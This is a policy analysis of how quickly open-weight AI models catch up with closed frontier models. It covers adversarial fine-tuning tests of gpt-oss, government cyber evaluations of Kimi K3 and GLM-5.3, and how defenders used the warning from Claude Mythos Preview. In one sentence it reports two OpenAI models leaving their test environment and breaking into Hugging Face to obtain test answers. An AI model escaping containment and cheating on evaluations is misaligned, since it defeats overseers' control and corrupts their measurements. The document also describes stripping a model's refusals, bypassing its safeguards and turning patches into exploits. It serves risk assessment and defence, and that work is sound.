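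This continued after the first reasoning models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and an updated version scored 155.2 in August. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times as large.

Developers can also post-train a base model that another developer has published. According to people quoted in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, Chinese developers keep catching up because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others improve it. If they are right, a delay at one company matters less than it seems when a good enough base model is already available. However, post-training cannot fully replace a larger pretraining run, particularly for tasks that require broad knowledge.

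Evaluators should repeat their most important tests on minor updates and popular modified versions of open models, as well as on flagships. If forecasters assume that Kimi K4 will be the next open model to catch up, they could miss an update to a model people already have that catches up first.

### Developers' willingness to publish weights

All the causes so far affect when an open developer can build a model, but the developer also has to decide to publish it. Meta once released its leading Llama models openly but kept Muse Spark closed at its launch on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark scored 152.6 on the ECI, more than any open model until K3 arrived 14 weeks later. The open frontier was lower during those weeks because of Meta's business decision.

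Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max had a similar effect. On 19 May 2026 it passed Gemini 3 Pro's score, which no open model did until K3 in July. If Alibaba had published Qwen3.7-Max's weights in May, open models would have lagged Gemini 3 Pro by 6.0 months instead of 7.9.

A technical lag and a refusal to publish look the same in a chart of open models, but a technical lag gives officials more protection. If no open developer can build a model, catching up takes months of work that outsiders can partly observe. If a developer has the model and withholds it, the wait can end overnight with a change of policy, a leak or a theft. Developers often change their policies on publishing models. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and later published gpt-oss. The Chinese company Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 became popular.

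Evaluators should keep two forecasts, one for when a developer outside the leading laboratories will have the capability and another for when someone will publish the weights of a model that has it. They can base the first on tests of closed models made by companies that have published weights before. For the second, @IT reports that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take more than 100 days. An announcement from a Chinese developer may therefore be the last public warning, about two weeks before the weights are published.

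Licences matter less for this purpose because criminals can ignore them once they have the model weights. Moonshot made its terms stricter between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest Qwen 3.8-Max model. Such terms may discourage companies, but they are more useful as a sign that a developer wants more income from its models and may close the next one.

New publishers can also replace those that leave. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Neither company depends on Chinese access to chips. On Raschka's tracker, Ergo was 84 days further behind closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. The lag would have grown by that much if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing and Ergo had been the best open model left.

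China's government could also affect release policy. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but exempts technology already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. In this form it might delay some releases without stopping them. The final list and the time taken to grant the first licences will show whether Chinese policy has shifted against open weights.

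### Whether the gap will close or widen for good

Predictions that the gap will close entirely mostly come from extending a trend on one index. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 if current rates held, but would never do so on the ECI.

Such predictions are also open to doubt because distillation and copied methods can bring a developer close to the frontier but not past it. To overtake, open developers would have to innovate faster than competitors with about ten times their computing power, which Epoch AI considers unlikely but not impossible. A leading laboratory could also close the gap by openly releasing its best model. If the leading laboratories all withheld their newest models instead, the gap between publicly available models would shrink while the actual gap grew.

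The case for a widening gap is stronger, at least for the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production hold Chinese developers back. The leading laboratories can also use their best models to speed up their research, so their lead could grow even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. However, Chinese chips will probably improve. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes a researcher who thinks the new rule could accelerate their adoption.

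Even if the gap between closed and open models widened, open models would eventually reach any given capability. If closed models gain 14 points a year on the ECI and open models gain 10.4, the lag grows by about four months with each year of progress by closed models. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, but when Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

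## Testing an open model before its weights are released

Once a developer has finished training an open model, evaluators can test it directly instead of inferring its abilities from those of closed models. The developer can still change its plans until the weights are public. These tests are the last warning available and should be the most accurate, but they may come only days before the release.

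A test before release has to estimate what other people could turn the model into. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, mainly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates do not measure what a model could become after other people modify it.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker could do with it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions about the larger model, gpt-oss-120b:

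1. Could an attacker fine-tune it to reach the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry, or in cyber?
2. Would its release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker OpenAI considered as a skilled group with good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The researchers assumed that this group could not build a comparable model from scratch. That assumption is more about the group's skill than its money, because training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

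OpenAI then simulated an attack on the model, using its own best training methods. It trained the model until refusals were close to zero, while preserving general ability. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyber, and kept both private. The next table shows the biology version's results on OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | Task | Result after further training |
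|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline (20%), below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | About level with o3, below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | Below o3 and the expert baseline (54%) |
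| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished protocol written by a specialist | Below o3 and the expert baseline (36.4%) |

Testing the published version can be misleading. On the long-form questions, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts. On four other tests run with SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

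For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated networks. Further training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three percentage points below o3's. On the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any scenario without hints. The training helped less than in biology partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

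OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was the strongest overall in biology, but at least one of the others came close on most tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither retrained version reached High. Since o3 was also below High and comparable open models already existed, OpenAI judged the added risk to be small and published the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only leading open model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

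### What outside reviewers could check

Repeating the study would have taken a lot of computing power, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and a new test whose answers were not online.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days and had not asked whether it should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, but did not change its conclusions as a result.

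METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders could therefore check how OpenAI measured the model but not whether its scores were low enough to fall short of High.

Although o3 was below the High threshold, it had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 may therefore have been only a little below High.

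### Whether a small addition justifies a release

Releasing a model adds little risk when equivalent weights are already public. Attackers could still have used Kimi K2 if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, for example. OpenAI had also retrained its own model but not the others, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already get from those other models.

However, the answer depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 was the main comparison at first, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Moonshot and Alibaba then released their models during the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss might therefore have counted as an advance at the start of the study, but it no longer did by the end. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss first, the other two companies could have cited it to argue that their own models were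 not an advance.

Such a chain can continue even if every developer reports its results accurately. Suppose tests cannot reliably detect a difference of less than five points, and each new model is four points better than the last. Every developer can truthfully report no significant advance, yet five releases raise the open frontier by 20 points. OpenAI's researchers saw this danger and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the risk a release adds.

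Their first question sets a fixed limit, because a model that reaches High fails the test regardless of what other companies have published. The limit holds only while every developer respects it. Once one developer publishes a model above the threshold, the next can argue that its own release adds little risk, and may well be right. The first developer to cross the threshold therefore makes the most important decision, and it has no equivalent release to cite.

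Comparing scores also leaves out how easily people can use a model. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. A release can therefore give more people access to existing capabilities without raising the highest score.

### The days between launch and download

OpenAI finished its tests before it announced gpt-oss. Many open models now appear first as an online service, and their developers publish the weights later. This gives outsiders a short period to test the model before anyone can download it.

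The Llama intervals in the table come from RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reported on 14 June that subscribers could use GLM-5.2 but that Z.ai had not yet uploaded the weights.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 18 July 2023 | Same day |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 96 days |
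| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | Same day |
| GLM-5.2 | By 14 June 2026 | Later in June 2026 | About two weeks at most |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days |

Outsiders may not know that this period has begun. Z.ai first offered a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the name Ox Alpha. It became popular on OpenRouter before Z.ai confirmed what it was and released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A developer's promise to release weights also doesn't reliably show when they will be available. Meta announced Muse Glimmer in early August 2026 with weights "coming soon", then announced a newer version before publishing those weights.

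A period of online service can also help the developer. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and revise their plans before giving up control. But low misuse during such a period is weak evidence of safety, because a criminal who knows the weights are coming in 11 days can wait.

### Seven days to test Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights were due to be released. In that week they ran the exploit-building test and the simulated network attack in which K3 did better than other open models but far worse than the best closed ones.

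The institutes could measure this through an online service partly because K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks. But outsiders normally can't retrain a model through an online service as freely as an attacker with the weights could, so the institutes' result, unlike OpenAI's, was not a worst-case estimate.

Before the assessment came out, Moonshot had already set a release date of 27 July, shown in a countdown on the model's download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). It published the weights on that date (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). The assessment contained no obvious reason to stop the release. If it had, the two institutes could have warned the public and appealed to Moonshot, but neither has authority over a Chinese company.

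A week is enough for question sets, hacking challenges and a few runs on a cyber range. It is too short for a study like OpenAI's, whose reviewers could propose only changes that would take at most 14 business days. That limit is almost three weeks, which is longer than the time between K3's launch and the release of its weights. A laboratory trial with novices takes months. Slow tests therefore have to begin before the launch, which requires the developer's cooperation.

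### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

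Z.ai's reason for delaying the weights was new, but the wait was no longer than the 10 to 14 days usual for Chinese developers. Z.ai might otherwise have published sooner, but outsiders got no more time than they would normally expect. Z.ai announced the two-week limit at the start (noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026), before it could know what the tests would find. It released the weights on 28 August (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

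Some of the new safeguards could not last beyond the delay in releasing the weights. Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model. However, its licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review.

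The partners' access may have had a more lasting benefit, because a flaw they found and repaired during those two weeks stays repaired. For finding and repairing flaws, the length of the delay matters more than the number of safeguards added.

### Capability gains after release

OpenAI's researchers listed several ways in which they might have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker could improve on all of these and would have no deadline.

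GLM-5.3 shows how large later gains can be. Z.ai launched it about two months after GLM-5.2, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on exploit-building tests. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Even an accurate test of GLM-5.2 before its release in June could have missed what Z.ai would make from the same base by August.

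Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computing power. But another company could do similar work for ordinary commercial reasons and publish the resulting model. METR pointed out that OpenAI's study excluded one such case, in which a biology start-up substantially retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights.

The two cases also suggest that OpenAI's cyber training may have been too narrow. OpenAI trained its model on 264 hacking challenges, but the model's hacking ability improved little, and it kept failing at general skills such as managing its time. Z.ai trained its model on many kinds of long programming and agent tasks, including some security work, and the model's hacking ability rose faster than the company expected. A worst-case study should therefore include further training in general agent skills as well as in the dangerous field.

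People can also discover new uses for a model that has not changed. On 29 October, two months after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Tse and colleagues treat worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release, but researchers have no agreed way to do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists how to rigorously estimate what a model could do after realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Until then, any safety margin below the danger threshold has to allow for later gains. For cyber, a margin of a few percentage points would be too small, since GLM-5.3 scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

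## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: a warning compared with its outcome

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview could build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. On 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers consider similarly capable at building exploits.

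### From the announcement to the weights

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) explains that the company expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the programme began with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

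| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports that the project has found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, which performs like closed models from February on AISI's narrow cyber tasks |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights for two weeks |
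| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 October | Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into attacks |

Open models gave much less warning. In the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 built a full exploit on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test. An agency that watched only open models would have had no clear sign of the change until Z.ai's announcement, two weeks before the weights came out.

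### Scoring the forecasts of spring 2026

Many of the warnings were too vague to score. Anthropic expected the ability to spread "eventually". On 28 April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-accelerated cyber threats were months away, according to *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026).

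One can reconstruct more precise forecasts by taking the date of Anthropic's announcement and adding the lags that researchers had published by the end of May. None of them offered the resulting dates as predictions about Mythos Preview, and their lags were for general capability, not hacking.

| Published lag | Months | Implied date of a match | Compared with 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, near-ties count | 4 | 7 August 2026 | 3 weeks early |
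| Epoch AI, near-ties don't count | 6 | 7 October 2026 | 6 weeks late |
| CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch | 8 | 7 December 2026 | 14 weeks late |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8–10 | 7 December 2026 to 7 February 2027 | 14 to 23 weeks late |

The lag rule would also have given too late a date. By early April, open models had matched seven of the record-setting closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, after a median lag of 7.2 months. Adding 7.2 months to 7 April gives mid-November, which is 11 weeks too late. Only two of the seven lags had been shorter than the 4.7 months between 7 April and 28 August, so a forecaster would have put the chance of a match by 28 August at about 29%.

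The shortest estimate was therefore the most accurate. An agency that had planned for four months would have been ready in time, while one that had planned for eight would have had more than three months of work left. But a single release cannot show which way of measuring the lag is best, and this comparison depends on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. The later scaling01 forecast of March 2027 was for Mythos Preview's estimated general capability, so GLM-5.3's hacking results do not refute it.

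### Whether GLM-5.3 is a match

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, while Z.ai compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a newer and stronger model that was in use by June. Anthropic's figures in the table come from *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Kumari, Tom's Hardware), and Z.ai's come from *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek).

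| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, full exploits | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| Anthropic | Internal test of taking control of programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Z.ai | CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |

The two sets of ExploitBench results are more consistent than they seem. The overall score credits partial progress, so a model can score 54% while completing a full exploit in only 12% of attempts. CAISI had earlier given Mythos Preview an overall score of 57.2%, less than three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's testing may produce slightly higher scores, since GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% there and 21.4% in CAISI's testing. Adjusting for that difference would put GLM-5.3 about six points behind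 Mythos Preview, still far closer than it is to Mythos 5.

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's two tests are small enough that they could be due to chance. The internal test is also too small to show much about progress among open models. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved none of its tasks, but if GLM-5.3 and one of these models were equally good and solved four tasks between them, GLM-5.3 would solve all four about 6% of the time. ExploitBench provides stronger evidence of a jump, because GLM-5.3 built 50 full exploits and its predecessor had built none in the July assessment.

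GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little. Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of it, and even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%. noze points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, 759 crashes yielded only nine flaws confirmed by human review.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber tests. According to Kumari, the comparison included American models that only vetted users could access. Four months before the release of the weights was late April, soon after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so CAISI's estimate is consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities.

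Epoch AI's cyber index, however, suggests that GLM-5.3 is behind Mythos Preview, because its lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Irregular's tests of longer attacks also suggest a gap. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 in a somewhat different set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Neither Anthropic's tests nor Z.ai's covered an attack on a whole company network, which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete on AISI's range. GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, the ability Anthropic warned about, but the evidence does not show that it matches Mythos Preview in every kind of hacking.

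All three testers have an interest in the result. Anthropic sells closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company was calling for regulation and considering a stock-market listing. A dangerous open competitor supports its case for government testing and makes its decision in April look wise. Z.ai gains customers from high scores, although it also published the ExploitBench result that put its model 24 points behind Mythos 5. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to show an American lead, which would give it a reason to find a longer lag. The testers' agreement that GLM-5.3 is good at building exploits is more convincing because their interests differ.

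In one session run by Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. This took about a day of the model's work and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests.

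### What defenders did with the interval

Firefox is the clearest case of defenders using the time well. Mozilla had already found 22 flaws with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview then helped Mozilla find 271 more, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

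Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits this improvement partly to Mythos Preview and partly to better ways of directing models and filtering out their false reports. The flaws it describes include two that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years.

Elsewhere, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and fix them. Two counts from that period cover open-source software, which anyone may use and small teams often maintain.

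| Flaws covered | Disclosed to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disclosed open-source findings (Cloud Security Alliance) | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| High or critical severity only (a news report on longform.social) | 530 | 75 | 14% |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Mozilla has a paid security team and controls its own releases, so it could act much faster than many of the open-source projects.

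These low shares were measured only 45 days after the announcement. Another 98 days remained before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so the shares do not show that defenders wasted the whole interval. Later progress is harder to judge. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates do not show when each finding became public.

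Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* is harsher. It objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that Anthropic withheld the details and that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws. The last objection may well be right, since even small models find flaws fairly well. It is less persuasive about building exploits, because Opus 4.6 failed every task on the internal test where Mythos Preview solved 6%.

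In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classed as critical, although Mozilla had already examined the code with several generations of leading models (Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*). Mozilla's head start therefore let it remove the flaws that models of the time could find, but stronger models found more.

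### Turning published fixes into attacks

A software fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes, described as ordinary improvements, before it ships the new version of Firefox. An attacker who can recognise a security fix among the other changes can use it against people who don't have the update yet.

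*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without human help. Epoch AI's researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and it chose the flaws and planned the attack itself. The model succeeded if it produced a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

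GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Memorization is less likely to explain these results than results on tests built from old flaws, because Z.ai had published the weights before these versions came out.

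The six successes are not independent, however, because the model rediscovered the same previously unknown flaw each time. It used the flaw to escape Firefox's sandbox, a compartment around each web page that is meant to keep malicious code away from the rest of the computer. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying a similar attack on Google's Chrome, without success. GLM-5.3 can therefore break through the defenses of some well-defended programs, but not all of them.

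Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) had reported a specific warning about this skill on 8 June. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and it built eight working exploits from them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. The Firefox results of the two studies are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted exploits for individual fixes, while Epoch AI required one complete attack on each version.

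People who learned of the skill from that report had less warning than the full lag. The report came out 62 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after the announcement, which left 81 days, or 2.7 months. Mozilla explained on 29 October how it would adapt. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to spread out fixes to different layers of defence, so that attackers see fewer clues to a complete attack at any one time.

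### Harm and benefit since the release

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it warned that cyberattacks could become much more frequent and unpredictable if others released such models without safeguards against misuse. Three months after GLM-5.3's release, there is little public evidence that this has happened. Anthropic and Epoch AI carried out their attacks in test environments, and public reports do not link any particular real attack to the model. Axios reported on 14 August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but that was before GLM-5.3's weights were available.

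The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety. Someone who runs the weights privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and a victim who finds an exploit usually can't tell which model, if any, helped to write it. Victims may also take months to discover or disclose a break-in. An increase in attacks during the autumn would not prove that GLM-5.3 caused it either, because attackers had alternatives. Anthropic found that its public models, with safeguards off, could build some exploits from published fixes. In one of the best-documented intrusions by AI that year, two closed OpenAI models left their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test (Clubic).

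The defensive benefits are easier to document. Z.ai reported that it had worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium or high severity. It had publicly disclosed 53 of the flaws by the time it announced GLM-5.3 (My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*). Anthropic's researchers reported the flaws they had found in a browser with GLM-5.3 to its maintainer, and Epoch AI's study led directly to a fix in Firefox.

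Z.ai presented the open release as an answer to Mythos Preview's restricted access. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools, as Baptista and Chen report. This argument has some merit, since most of these teams were never part of Project Glasswing. But the projects that struggled to fix the flaws Anthropic reported to them lacked people to write fixes, and a model that finds more bugs does not solve that problem unless it also writes fixes they can trust.

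### The earlier warning about GPT-2

OpenAI had given a similar warning seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

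On 22 August 2019, a little over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own model of the same size. The computing to train it cost about $50,000. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both right that others would soon have the capability they warned about, but Anthropic had measured the danger more directly. OpenAI saw that GPT-2 wrote fluent text and inferred that people might do harm with it. But propagandists and spammers could already write or copy fluent text cheaply, and GPT-2's longer texts often became incoherent. Anthropic measured working exploits, which had previously required scarce expertise. That is a better reason to expect harm, though an attacker still has to choose a target, get an exploit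 onto the target's computers and profit from the attack.

The warning about GPT-2 was therefore wrong about harm but right that the model would spread. GLM-5.3 confirmed the Claude Mythos Preview warning that the ability to build exploits would spread, but the question of harm is still open. Together, the two cases disprove the claims that developers' warnings are only publicity and that a capability becomes harmful as soon as anyone can download it.

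Two cases cannot show how often such warnings come true. Even if GLM-5.3 eventually causes serious harm, one harmful release out of two would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 99%. The cases are also well known because a developer raised an alarm, so they provide no evidence about dangers that nobody announced.

A good warning can also look like a false alarm, because defenders who act on it reduce the harm. Evaluators could partly test for this by running GLM-5.3 on a version of Firefox from before April 2026. If the model can find and exploit many of the flaws that Mozilla has since fixed, the fixes removed flaws that attackers could have used from 28 August. If it finds few of them, the head start protected Firefox less than the number of fixes suggests.

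## What can be done between the warning and the release

Defenders had 143 days between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but too short for most legislatures to pass a law. If open models lag by four to eight months and the news takes a month to reach officials, they have three to seven months to act, so any measure that takes longer has to start before the warning.

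### Matching responses to the time available

The times in this table are rough estimates and assume that work starts when the warning arrives.

| Response | Time needed | Ready in 3 months? | Ready in 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert companies and install existing security updates | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare a model that an incident team can run on its own computers | Weeks | Yes | Yes |
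| Give defenders early access and fix the flaws they find | Months | Partly | Mostly, at well-staffed software companies |
| Get more DNA suppliers to check their orders | Months | Partly | Probably |
| Restrict a material under existing legal powers | Months | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Pass a new law | One to several years | No | Rarely |
| Replace insecure software, prepare for new pathogens or negotiate a treaty | Years | No | No |

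Alerts and updates are more useful than they may seem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing updates, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Companies can fix these weaknesses without knowing which new flaws a future open model will find. But an alert does little about a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

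Early access for defenders can begin as soon as a developer announces a closed model, as it did with Project Glasswing. Building public institutions around it takes longer. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, the order provides for trusted partners to get early access to the strongest models to protect critical infrastructure. It also calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

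The White House announced such a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, when 98 of the 143 days had passed. It checks reports of flaws found using AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were fixed.

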